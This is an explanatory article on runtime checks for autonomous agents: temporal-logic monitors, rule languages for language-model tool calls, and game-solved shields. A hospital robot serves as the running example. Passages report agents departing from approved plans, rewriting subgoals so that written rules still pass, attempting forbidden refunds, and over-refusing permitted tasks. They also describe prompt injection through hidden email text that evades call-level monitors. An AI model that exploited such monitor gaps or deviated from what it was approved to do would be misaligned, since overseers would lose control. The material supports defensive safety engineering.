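# Runtime shields and safety envelopes for an agent's own plan changes

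## Agents that change their plans, and the checks made before execution

An autonomous agent works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents built on large language models. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these software agents as systems with persistent objectives that perceive their surroundings, plan several steps ahead and act through tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. An agent often has to change its plan partway through a job because an obstacle blocks the route, a tool fails or new information arrives. Whoever approved the old plan has not seen the new one, so engineers add checks that compare the change with fixed rules and can stop it before the agent acts on it. Runtime shields and safety envelopes are two families of such checks.

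### The blocked corridor

In an invented example, a nurse sends a hospital robot to the laboratory with a blood sample and tells it to take corridor A and arrive by 10:00. Halfway there, the robot finds a row of beds blocking the corridor and proposes a detour along corridor B, which is longer and leads past a door into the operating area. The robot must follow three rules whatever happens: never enter the operating area without clearance, never let the battery fall below 10%, and never open the sample box outside the laboratory.

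The hospital is the robot's *principal*, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from principal-agent theory in economics, which deals with the difficulty of overseeing someone who acts for you. A *plan* is the sequence of actions an agent intends to perform, here the drive along corridor A and the handover at the laboratory. A *plan change* is a revision that the agent itself proposes to the plan its principal gave it or approved. A *deviation* is one or more actions that depart from that plan. A robot that proposes corridor B and waits for an answer has made a plan change but has not yet deviated. If it turns round and drives off without proposing anything, it has deviated, and there was no proposal to check beforehand.

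The *trace* is the sequence of actions and observations in one execution. The robot's trace contains positions, door signals and battery readings. For software agents, the trace in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) contains each tool call with its arguments and result. A *hard rule* is a requirement that no execution may break, whatever the gain, and the *safety specification* is a set of hard rules. The 10:00 deadline is part of the task, not a hard rule, so the robot can miss it without violating its safety specification.

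An agent can change its plan without changing its task. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task*, illustrate the difference with an agent that has to pay an invoice. If the usual payment route goes down and the agent uses another approved one, only the plan has changed; if the payee changes, the task has. Whether the old plan still runs is poor evidence of whether the task is the same. In small models that they could search exhaustively, a saved solution failed in 32 of 96 modified cases where a different approved route would still have worked, and it succeeded in 16 where the task had changed. In the hospital example, using corridor B changes only the plan, but leaving the sample in a ward refrigerator would change the task.

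### Why agents replan

According to Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, agents usually change their plans when they observe something new, when an operation fails, or when they delegate part of the work and have to fit the results together. Some designs include plan revision as a built-in step. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes phone-operating agents in which one component compiles the user's instruction into an ordered list of subgoals and another carries them out. If execution runs into trouble, the planning component can revise the current subgoal or replan the later ones.

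A longer instruction can cover only some cases. The nurse could have named corridor B as a fallback, but probably could not have anticipated the wet floor in corridor B, the lift that is out of service, or the colleague who stops the robot and wants the sample back. Listing every such case with the right response would mean doing the planning in advance. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call the agent's resulting discretion unavoidable, because people delegate with short requests, such as an order to fix a piece of code, and do not define how the agent should carry them out.

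For the same study, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and found 6,623 reported instances in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. In 11.5% of these, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In 0.5%, it kept to a plan that no longer fit the circumstances. These are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how often either happens, and users seldom have reason to post about a sensible change of plan. The researchers also showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users, and the failures those users had met most often were not the ones reported most often on the forums.

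Studies that track language-model agents step by step give firmer evidence of how closely they follow their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software faults. Its standard instructions tell the agent to find the fault, reproduce it with a test, patch the code and validate the patch, but nothing enforces this plan. Agents running on GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test and adapted their approach to the difficulty of the problem. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) had agents write their own plans, then gave each plan to a general-purpose executor that works one step at a time. Between 12% and 68% of runs kept the declared steps in order, depending on the model and benchmark. For plans of more than ten steps, the share was below a third for every pairing of model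 and benchmark.

So approving a plan does not by itself give a principal much assurance about what will happen. Still, not every deviation is a fault. The robot that waits behind the beds until noon has followed its plan exactly, and Liu and colleagues also found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan.

### Where a check can sit

A check can run directly before the next action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules for such checks. One rule runs before a bank transfer and requires the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a family member. For the robot, the next action might be a turn towards the door of the operating area. A *monitor*, which is a program that reads the trace step by step, can check whether a clearance arrived beforehand. But a turn into corridor B can be harmless in itself and still commit the robot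 to a journey that its battery will not cover. A *shield* prevents this by blocking or replacing any action that would make a later violation unavoidable.

A check can also examine the whole revised plan before any of it runs, including the detour's length, the doors along it and its battery use. He and colleagues' system does this for software agents. If a plan to cancel a flight booking omits the mandatory step of finding out whether the passenger has already flown, the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tools.

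Both checks can miss a change in the agent's goal. Suppose the robot stays in permitted corridors and keeps the box shut, but replaces the subgoal "hand over the sample in the laboratory" with "leave the box outside the laboratory door". It has broken no hard rule. Zhu and Wang check the change of subgoal itself. In their software examples, a test of single actions would let through a recovery step that uses a permitted tool but extends its reach from one account to all accounts, or a delegated task that is given an easier completion condition.

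For moving machines, checks can also be made on the physical state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism between the main controller and the motors or control surfaces. It passes commands through unchanged while the machine stays inside its *safety envelope*, and otherwise modifies or replaces them. The envelope is the set of states from which a trusted fallback can still keep the system safe. If a visitor steps in front of the robot, the brakes have to work regardless of which corridor the robot is in or why it is there.

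The four places differ in what the check takes in and in what it can answer.

| Place of the check | Example | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Wang and colleagues | The trace so far, the proposed action, the rules | No intervention, or: stop, ask the user, run a substitute action, have the language model re-examine its choice |
| Whole revised plan | He and colleagues | The plan in a formal notation, the rules, a contract for each tool | Acceptance, or a diagnosis that the agent uses to repair the plan |
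| Change of subgoal | Zhu and Wang | The approved task, the current goals, the proposed change with evidence that it stays within the task | Allow, deny, indeterminate, reauthorize |
| Physical state | Hobbs and colleagues | The measured state, the desired command, a model of the machine's motion | The same command, or a safe one in its place |

Most of these answers are variants of allow, deny, replace and ask again, but two of Zhu and Wang's need explaining. "Indeterminate" covers a proposal that the checker can neither clear nor refute, for instance because the search grew too large. The change does not take effect, though nobody has found anything wrong with it. "Reauthorize" applies when the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the evidence was drawn up. For example, a clearance that has since been withdrawn should not open the door. A bare denial leaves the robot behind the beds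 with time running out.

Every check that reasons about the future depends on an *environment model*, a simplified description of how the world responds to actions. The table has no single name for this input. Hobbs and colleagues use equations of motion, while He and colleagues use the contracts, which state what each tool is guaranteed to return. For the robot, the model might be a floor map showing how much battery each stretch uses, and any guarantee about the rest of the detour is only as reliable as that map. A rule that only checks the present action against what has already happened needs very little of this information.

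Designers can put checks at more than one point. The system from He and colleagues verifies the plan first and then tests each tool call, since the agent may depart from a verified plan. The field leans towards checking before execution. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and classed 15 as working before execution, 8 during it and 6 after it. A check after execution can inform the next run but can't prevent harm in the current one. Most of the methods that work before execution need a finite workflow fixed beforehand, which makes them awkward to use with an agent that changes its plan during a run.

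### From security monitors to language-model agents

The idea has older roots in computer security and control engineering. In computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterized the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and halting it when it is about to break one. *More Enforceable Security Policies* added monitors that can insert or suppress actions and let the program continue. Control engineers developed something similar while working on reliability. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Crenshaw (2008) dates to 2001, describes an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can trust. F-16 fighters have carried a system of this general type since late 2014. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine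 times the force of gravity, and the system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shields brought the two lines of work together for learning agents. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues took up an earlier proposal by Bloem and others and attached a shield to agents that learn by trial and error, so that the agents could explore without breaking their safety specification. For language-model agents, Wang and colleagues published their rule language in 2025, and He and colleagues' plan verifier and Zhu and Wang's subgoal check followed in autumn 2026. Over these 25 years, checks have expanded from single program actions to whole plans and then to the goals behind them. In practice, however, Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees of runtime monitors for language-model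 agents still cover only single steps or short sequences of steps.

### Two questions about a pass

If the robot's detour passes every check the hospital has installed, this shows only that the detour satisfies the rules as written, given the sensor readings and an environment model that may be wrong about corridor B.

Passing the check does not show that the detour serves the hospital. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, engineers use verification to establish whether a system meets its requirements, and validation to establish whether it meets its users' needs. In a similar distinction for a single run, He and colleagues treat *conformance*, which means that a trace breaks none of the written rules, as one criterion of success and the outcome the user wanted as another. A run can meet the first criterion and fall far short of the second. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded agent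 runs through the rule language of Wang and colleagues, using three rules aimed at file deletion, outgoing data and access to system files. The failures under study were of another kind, such as an agent that rewrites its goal or drifts out of its role. This mismatch reflects a weakness in those three rules more than in rule-checking in general, and a hospital could write better ones. But the robot's own three rules, though sensible, would let it drive back to its charging dock with the sample still locked in the box.

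## Writing hard rules in temporal logic and testing the next action

To check a rule such as "never enter the operating area without clearance", a program needs the rule in a form it can evaluate on a trace. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, provides such a form. Its basic units are propositions, statements such as "the robot enters the operating area" that are either true or false at each step. Connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if … then") combine propositions within a step, and temporal operators relate one step to others.

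| Operator | Holds at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p (G p) | p holds now and at every later step | The battery stays above 10%. |
| eventually p (F p) | p holds now or at some later step | The robot reaches the laboratory. |
| next p (X p) | p holds at the following step | The robot reports the blocked corridor in its next action. |
| p until q (p U q) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | The robot waits until the lift arrives. |
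| p since q (p S q) | q held now or earlier, and p has held at every step after that | The box has stayed shut since the nurse closed it. |

The first four operators look forward in time, while "since" looks back. "Since" therefore suits a check that runs before an action, because the monitor has a record only of past events.

Two of the robot's hard rules need only the operator G, "always". The battery rule is G (battery ≥ 10%), and the box rule is G (open → in_laboratory), where the arrow means "if … then". A monitor can test both by looking at the current step, but the clearance rule also depends on what happened earlier.

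### The clearance rule as an automaton

With "since", the clearance rule becomes:

G (enter → (¬withdrawn S granted))

The robot may enter the operating area only if someone has granted clearance and no one has withdrawn it since. The sign ¬ means "not".

A monitor can test this rule with an automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as events arrive. This way, the monitor doesn't have to reread the whole trace at every step. This rule needs three states, and the robot starts in "no clearance".

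| Current state | Clearance granted | Clearance withdrawn | Robot enters | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance | Clearance | No clearance | Broken | No clearance |
| Clearance | Clearance | No clearance | Clearance | Clearance |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Suppose a wet floor closes the far end of corridor B, so the only remaining route goes through the operating area. Here are two versions of that detour.

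| Step | Allowed detour | State | Denied detour | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot turns into corridor B | No clearance | Robot turns into corridor B | No clearance |
| 2 | Ward manager grants clearance | Clearance | Ward manager grants clearance | Clearance |
| 3 | Robot drives up to the door | Clearance | Ward manager withdraws clearance | No clearance |
| 4 | Robot proposes to enter | Clearance, so allow | Robot proposes to enter | Broken, so block |

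At step 4 the monitor computes the new state before the robot moves. In the denied detour it blocks the proposal and leaves it out of the trace, so the state goes back to "no clearance" and the robot can ask again.

The proposed action at step 4 is the same in both detours, and only the history differs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents four constructed software examples of this kind. In one, an agent pays a refund before it has checked the refund policy. Every call in the four traces is legitimate by itself, and only the order, history or number of calls breaks a rule. The automata caught all four violations, which a check without memory would miss.

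The automaton tests only one step at a time, so a shield is still needed to catch a detour that requires more charge than the battery has.

### Broken, satisfied for good, still open

During a run, the monitor has only the start of the trace, and whether a formula is true can depend on the rest. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts from earlier work on monitoring. A rule is *broken* if no continuation of the trace could satisfy it, *satisfied for good* if no continuation could break it, and *still open* otherwise.

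During a run, the clearance rule can be broken or still open, but never permanently satisfied, because the robot might yet enter without clearance. The rule is a *safety property*, a requirement whose every violation shows at some finite point in the trace. "Eventually hand over the sample" is a *liveness property*, which no finite trace can permanently violate. It stays open until the handover, however long that takes, and is then permanently satisfied. So when a monitor passes an action under a hard "always" rule, its verdict is usually "still open", meaning that nothing has gone wrong so far.

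Alamdari and colleagues compute the verdicts by rewriting the formula after each step, a technique known as progression. The new formula states what the rest of the trace has to satisfy. Take a simpler version of the clearance rule, without "since":

(¬enter U granted) ∨ G ¬enter

The robot stays out until somebody grants clearance, or (∨) it stays out forever. When the robot turns into corridor B, the formula doesn't change. If the robot enters at this point, the formula reduces to "false" and the rule is broken. If the ward manager grants clearance, the formula reduces to "true" and the rule is satisfied for good, so the monitor has nothing left to check, even if the ward manager withdraws the clearance a minute later. Xiao and colleagues use this pattern to require a policy check before a refund, where it works well because nobody withdraws a policy check. It is the wrong formula for the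 operating area, where clearance can be withdrawn.

Progression keeps each rule separate and readable, so the monitor can report which rule was broken, and an operator can add a rule during a run. Xiao and colleagues also use progression, and note that its violation reports are always correct but may come late, because a rewritten formula can be impossible to satisfy before it reduces to "false".

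### Testing an agent's next call

AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang and colleagues, has no temporal operators. A rule consists of a trigger, one or more predicates and a response. The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. The predicates are ordinary program functions, and the response follows if they all return true. For example, one rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. A rule about the order of events is possible, but somebody has to write the code that searches the trace.

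The researchers wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these. Of the misses, 58 came from two categories with no flags, where the code did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those categories, the detection rate was 91%. About one in six flagged programs proved harmless on inspection. For household robots, the rules cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero in all ten hazard categories, from a high of 79% in one of them, while the rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules in place, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Because the rules were tailored to the risks in the tests, these results show that the language can express known hazards but are weak evidence about hazards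 that nobody has listed.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run the check while the language model is still generating the call. Their system, Agent-C, offers rule forms such as "Before" and "After". In an online shop, a "Before" rule can require that the agent has successfully looked up the customer's identity before it opens an order, and that the order belongs to this customer. Agent-C checks who the order belongs to by querying the shop's database.

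Once the model has produced a tool's name and all the arguments, Agent-C appends the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a single logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, to check whether some continuation of the run would still satisfy every rule. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can go back to the point in the text where the call began. Commercial models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt them again from the start.

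The test used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The researchers added 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids. The results below are for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the ordinary retail tasks.

| Check on the agent | Runs that broke no rule | Runs that broke no rule and completed the task |
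|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C's 100% follows from its design, which blocks any call that would break a rule, so the right-hand column is more informative. Almost half of its runs broke no rule but still didn't complete the customer's request. Its lead over AgentSpec also depends on the task. On the airline set with the same model, AgentSpec completed slightly more requests (38.7% against 35.8%).

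Stronger models need the check less on ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93% of ordinary runs without any check, but in only 24% of adversarial runs. In one adversarial run, a user demanded a PayPal refund for a credit card purchase, and the model tried to comply despite having the policy in its instructions. With Agent-C, it broke no rule in either set. Agent-C also made runs slower, and those with Qwen3-32B took 44% longer across the ordinary tasks than without a check.

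### Follow-up duties

A rule can also require the agent to do something later. If the hospital requires the robot to sign a log after every handover, the formula is G (handover → F log). From the handover until the signature, the robot has an *obligation*, a required action it has not yet performed. The robot can still satisfy the rule during this time, but it will have broken the rule if the run ends before it signs.

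Xiao and colleagues designed ContrAgent for such duties. Each of its contracts has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must provide as long as the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the guarantee may be that the agent keeps refunds within the authorized limit. Separating the two helps to show afterwards whether the agent or its surroundings failed.

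A monitor that only blocks actions could not make the robot sign the log. ContrAgent also prompts the agent, in a way that depends on when the duty is due. If the required action must come next, it tells the agent so and blocks everything else. If the action may come at any later time, the system can never block a call for being too late. Instead, it waits until the session is about to end, reminds the agent of what is outstanding, and records a failure if the agent still does not act.

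On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains. Without any safeguard, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks and held back on 32% of the forbidden ones. Putting the procedures in its instructions made it hold back on 94% of forbidden tasks, but it completed only 64% of permitted ones because it refused too much. With a second language model as a guard, it held back on 98% of forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of permitted ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of permitted tasks and held back on 98% of forbidden ones. When the researchers used a weaker model as the agent, it still held back on 98% of forbidden tasks with ContrAgent, but on only 45% with the instructions alone.

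ContrAgent did less well against harm that doesn't show up in a tool call. In a replay of recorded attacks that used hidden text in an email or search result to try to steer the agent, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks worked entirely through the text of the agent's reply.

An agent can also score very badly under strict rules for a trivial reason. In another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed no task reliably without breaking a written rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the same one, a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Leaving that rule out raised the share of tasks it completed reliably and without violations from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain. Whoever turns a policy document into hard rules has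 to decide which sentences should be enforced that strictly.

### Recognizing the events

All of these monitors require a way to determine which propositions are true at each step. This is simple for a tool call, because a program can read its name and arguments directly. For a rule such as "greet the customer warmly before anything else", a program has to decide whether a sentence was a warm greeting. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to make these decisions and a formula to check the order of events. They prove that their monitor's final verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, but a language model cannot guarantee perfect labels.

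They tested the division of labor on action logs from simulated parcel delivery, cooking and science experiments. Some language models had to find rule violations themselves, using the log and an English description of the rules. Others only labeled the events, and the monitor checked the rules. Even small models used as labelers matched or outperformed the strongest models used as judges. In controlled experiments, the models got markedly worse at reasoning about the order of events as the events lay further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. However, the test favors the monitor because the correct answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels. Wherever a formula failed to match its English description, the mistake counted against the judges.

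### From a sentence to a formula

Writing the formula can itself introduce errors. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues tested an early system for robots in which GPT-4 translated English safety rules into temporal logic. The formulas were compiled into an automaton that blocked a robot agent's unsafe actions and explained why, so that the agent could replan. With unchecked translations, 84% of runs stayed safe in a navigation test and 94% in a test with household objects. Once experts had verified the formulas, every run in both tests stayed safe. Task completion also rose, from 76% to 98% in the navigation test and from 88% to 98% in the household test, so the faulty formulas had been blocking useful actions as well as allowing unsafe ones.

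Wang and colleagues had a later model, OpenAI's o1, write AgentSpec rules from short safety guidelines and a tenth of the risky cases. For household robots, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. On the usual definitions, this means nearly all the cases the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed about three in ten dangerous cases. The paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which does not fit with that recall. A rule about lighted candles failed to check whether the robot was holding one, and another did not forbid putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Other rules were too broad. When told to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering the plants. For the self-driving system, the machine-written rules prevented five of eight violations. One of these rules limited speed in fog and rain, but only in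 the fast lane.

Kamath and colleagues got better rules from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rules for the retail tasks gave the same results as the handwritten ones, with some superfluous checks. But the model worked from a detailed company policy, which leaves much less to fill in than "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results". Handwritten rules can also have gaps. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but their published formula accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checks that the card exists and belongs to the customer, the formula is looser than the policy.

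The clearance formula has a similar gap. It restricts only entry to the operating area, so a robot that is already inside when the ward manager withdraws clearance may stay. The English rule doesn't specify whether the robot should leave, so the hospital would have to decide.

Xiao and colleagues reduce such errors by restricting a language model to a fixed list of propositions, then translating each formula back into English for a person to review. This helps with wrong formulas, but a reviewer may not notice a missing rule. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, their rules caught 75.1%. Correcting the labels of the most influential proposition raised this only to 75.4%, and the researchers attribute the remaining misses to situations that no contract covered.

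### Requirements that resist translation

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how much of a whole policy can become a check of this sort. They went through 126 requirements for an airline's service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The share was 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. The overall figure is a rough guide because language models generated the medical policy. The cases were also favorable, since only seven of the 80 agent safety benchmarks the researchers reviewed stated requirements precise enough to verify, and most of those seven concerned agents with a narrow job and few tools.

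Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements called for temporal logic or for tracking where information flows. Simple checks sufficed for the rest, such as comparing the passenger's name with the name on the ticket before a cancellation. Similarly, rules about values and thresholds accounted for at least 74% of the violations that Xiao and colleagues caught in each model's SOPBench recordings. One reason may be that a company's database already stores much of the history an automaton would have to track. If the hospital's door system stores whether the robot currently holds a valid clearance, the monitor can look it up at the door and needs no automaton. Temporal logic is useful where no other system keeps the relevant history.

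Without the checks, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, even though their instructions included the full policy. Adding the checks did not lower the task completion rate. For the car assistant, the rate rose from 59% to 72%, apparently because the agent could try something else after receiving an error message.

Hong and colleagues sort the requirements that code could not enforce into four kinds. Some concern manner, such as staying neutral in tone, and some forbid the agent from making things up. Others prescribe a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. Temporal logic can describe that order, but these steps take place in conversation, where no tool call marks them. The rest depend on common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the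 customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking.

A designer can often replace such a requirement with a cruder one that code can test. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule without error, but it would keep the tools blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

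## Shields that look ahead for unavoidable violations

The hospital robot's battery must never fall below 10%. A monitor can check this rule before every step, but if it looks only one step ahead, it may detect a problem too late. Suppose each corridor segment uses 4% of a full charge, and waiting also uses some power. The robot is at a junction with 22% left. Taking one branch would put it two segments from the charger, and taking the other would put it three segments away. Either step leaves it with 18%, so the monitor allows both.

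| | Branch ending two segments from the charger | Branch ending three segments from the charger |
|---|---|---|
| After the step | 18%, two segments to go | 18%, three segments to go |
| One segment back | 14%, one segment to go | 14%, two segments to go |
| Two segments back | 10%, at the charger | 10%, one segment to go |
| Three segments back | | 6%, at the charger, rule broken |

On the longer branch, the monitor first intervenes when the robot is one segment short of the charger with exactly 10% battery charge. The monitor can block the last segment, but the battery then drains below 10% anyway while the robot stands in the corridor. This violation became unavoidable with a step the robot took three steps earlier.

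To catch that step, a check has to work backwards from the charger. From d segments away, the robot needs 4d percent to get back, plus the 10% it must keep. Driving there uses another 4%, so the robot needs at least 14 + 4d percent before the step. For d = 2 this is 22%, which the robot has, and for d = 3 it is 26%, which is more than it has. A shield therefore allows the step to d = 2 and blocks the step to d = 3, even though the robot would still have 18% after taking it.

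### Solving a game before the run

This formula is enough for one battery and one charger, but designers need a general method once there are several rules, and doors and corridors that may be closed. Alshiekh and colleagues calculate the shield in advance from two automata, one representing the rules, like the clearance automaton in the previous section, and the other modeling the environment. The environment model can be much coarser than the real building, as long as it includes everything relevant that could happen there.

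The method combines the two automata, so that each combined state g contains the state of every rule and the state of the surroundings. It then defines a game on these states between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks an observation l, such as "corridor B is blocked", and then the system picks an action a. The next state is δ(g, l, a). The system wins if no rule is ever broken. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the calculation covers the worst case the model permits.

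The *winning region* W is the set of states from which the system can keep winning forever, whatever the environment does. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to find it. The procedure starts with all states and removes those in which no action is certain to keep the game inside the set. Each removal may leave other states without such an action, so the procedure repeats until there are no more states to remove. For the robot, it first removes every state with less than 10% charge. Later it removes states such as "one segment from the charger with 13%", where driving to the charger would leave 9% and waiting only delays the violation. The remaining states are those in which a robot d segments from the charger has at least 10 + 4d percent charge.

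During the run, the shield only has to look up which actions stay in this region:

allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

For the robot, this gives the same threshold as before. A step to distance d uses 4%, and the robot must have at least 10 + 4d percent left afterward, so it must start the step with at least 14 + 4d percent.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that no run under it breaks a rule as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. The run starts in W, and every allowed action leads to a state in W. Each state in W has at least one such action after every possible observation, since the procedure would otherwise have removed it. The shield therefore always has an action to allow, and the run never reaches a state that breaks a rule.

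They also prove *minimal interference*, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. A blocked action leads out of W, where the environment has a sequence of moves, all possible under the model, that forces a violation whatever the agent does next. The rules are safety properties, so the violation comes after finitely many moves. There is therefore at least one environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the violation has a positive probability that no later action can remove. A shield that allowed the action would not be correct in that environment.

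*Permissiveness* is how much acceptable behavior a check leaves untouched. A shield that blocks nothing it could safely allow is *maximally permissive*. This proof shows that the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is maximally permissive relative to its model, though it may still block harmless steps in the real building. Corsi and colleagues divide a robot's surroundings into a grid and note that a coarser grid makes the shield stricter than necessary, while a finer one takes longer to compute.

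Alshiekh and colleagues' main worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter per second flows out, and 1 to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the controller must keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The combined game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. An open valve can add 6 liters in three seconds if nothing flows out, so the level can rise from 93 to 99, but from 94 it could reach the forbidden 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters, since up to 3 liters can drain before a closed valve may open again.

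The numbers 93 and 4 follow from how the three-second rule limits later choices, and are not written into the rules themselves. The model gives only a range for the outflow, and the shield has to be safe for every value in that range. It therefore also forbids openings that would usually have turned out well because some water would have flowed out in the meantime.

### Offering safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

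A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions to pick from, or afterward, by letting a safe choice through and overwriting an unsafe one. Both versions use the same winning region.

The list suits an agent that can adapt its plan. At the junction, the robot would learn that the long branch is closed to it and could plan a new route through the remaining options. But the agent has to be built to accept such a list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library with both versions. The list works only with learning algorithms that can exclude actions before choosing.

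Overwriting works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and doesn't know it has a shield. But an agent that plans several steps ahead could run into trouble if it isn't told about a correction. For example, a robot may propose the next step of a route it is no longer on.

Overwriting also affects what an agent learns. Suppose the robot chooses the long branch during training and the shield sends it down the short one. The designers can penalize the robot for choosing the long branch, but it may still do so. If they instead credit the long branch with the reward the short one earned, the robot has no reason to avoid the long branch. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training in either case.

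In the experiments, shielding did not make the agents worse at their tasks. A simulated car learned more quickly to drive around a block when it had a shield, and it never crashed. Without one, it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score but prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine may surface. These were simulations, and the researchers had a suitable model of the environment for each.

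### Choosing the substitute

When a shield overwrites an action, the rules usually allow several substitutes. If the robot proposes the long branch, the shield could send it down the short one, back towards the charger, or along a third corridor. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield can substitute any action that stays in W, as long as it always picks the same one in the same situation.

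The substitute is therefore itself a deviation, one that neither the nurse asked for nor the robot proposed. It is safe by the three hard rules, but the calculation doesn't account for the blood sample.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield makes its own choice only if every action on the list is unsafe. The robot could then name the short branch as its second preference. Pranger and Könighofer let users of their library choose a fixed action such as braking, the lowest-risk action, or the safe action that the agent values most. Corsi and colleagues pick the safe control command numerically closest to the one proposed. This makes sense for speeds and steering angles, but corridors have no such scale. Corsi and colleagues note that the closest command need not be the best in the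 long run, and they call the choice of the best substitute an open problem.

### Staying close to the original output

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis*, where they already considered desired behavior that nobody writes down. They wanted to protect complex hardware designs that were too large to verify completely. One of their examples is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. It must never show green to both roads, it must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and it must not switch the green light from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red.

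A shield that always showed red in every direction would satisfy all three rules, but it would stop all traffic. The real controller may contain elaborate methods for keeping traffic moving, which the three rules don't cover. To preserve such unspecified qualities, Bloem and colleagues require the shield to change the output only when necessary and as little as possible. They prove that a shield meeting their definition cannot deviate from the controller's output until a violation by the controller has become unavoidable.

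Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller now gives green to the highway as well. The shield can correct this by turning the highway red or turning both roads red. It cannot determine which of these permitted outputs a working controller would have produced, and the answer affects what counts as a violation in the next step. After the correction, the shield therefore tracks both possibilities and discards one when a later output rules it out.

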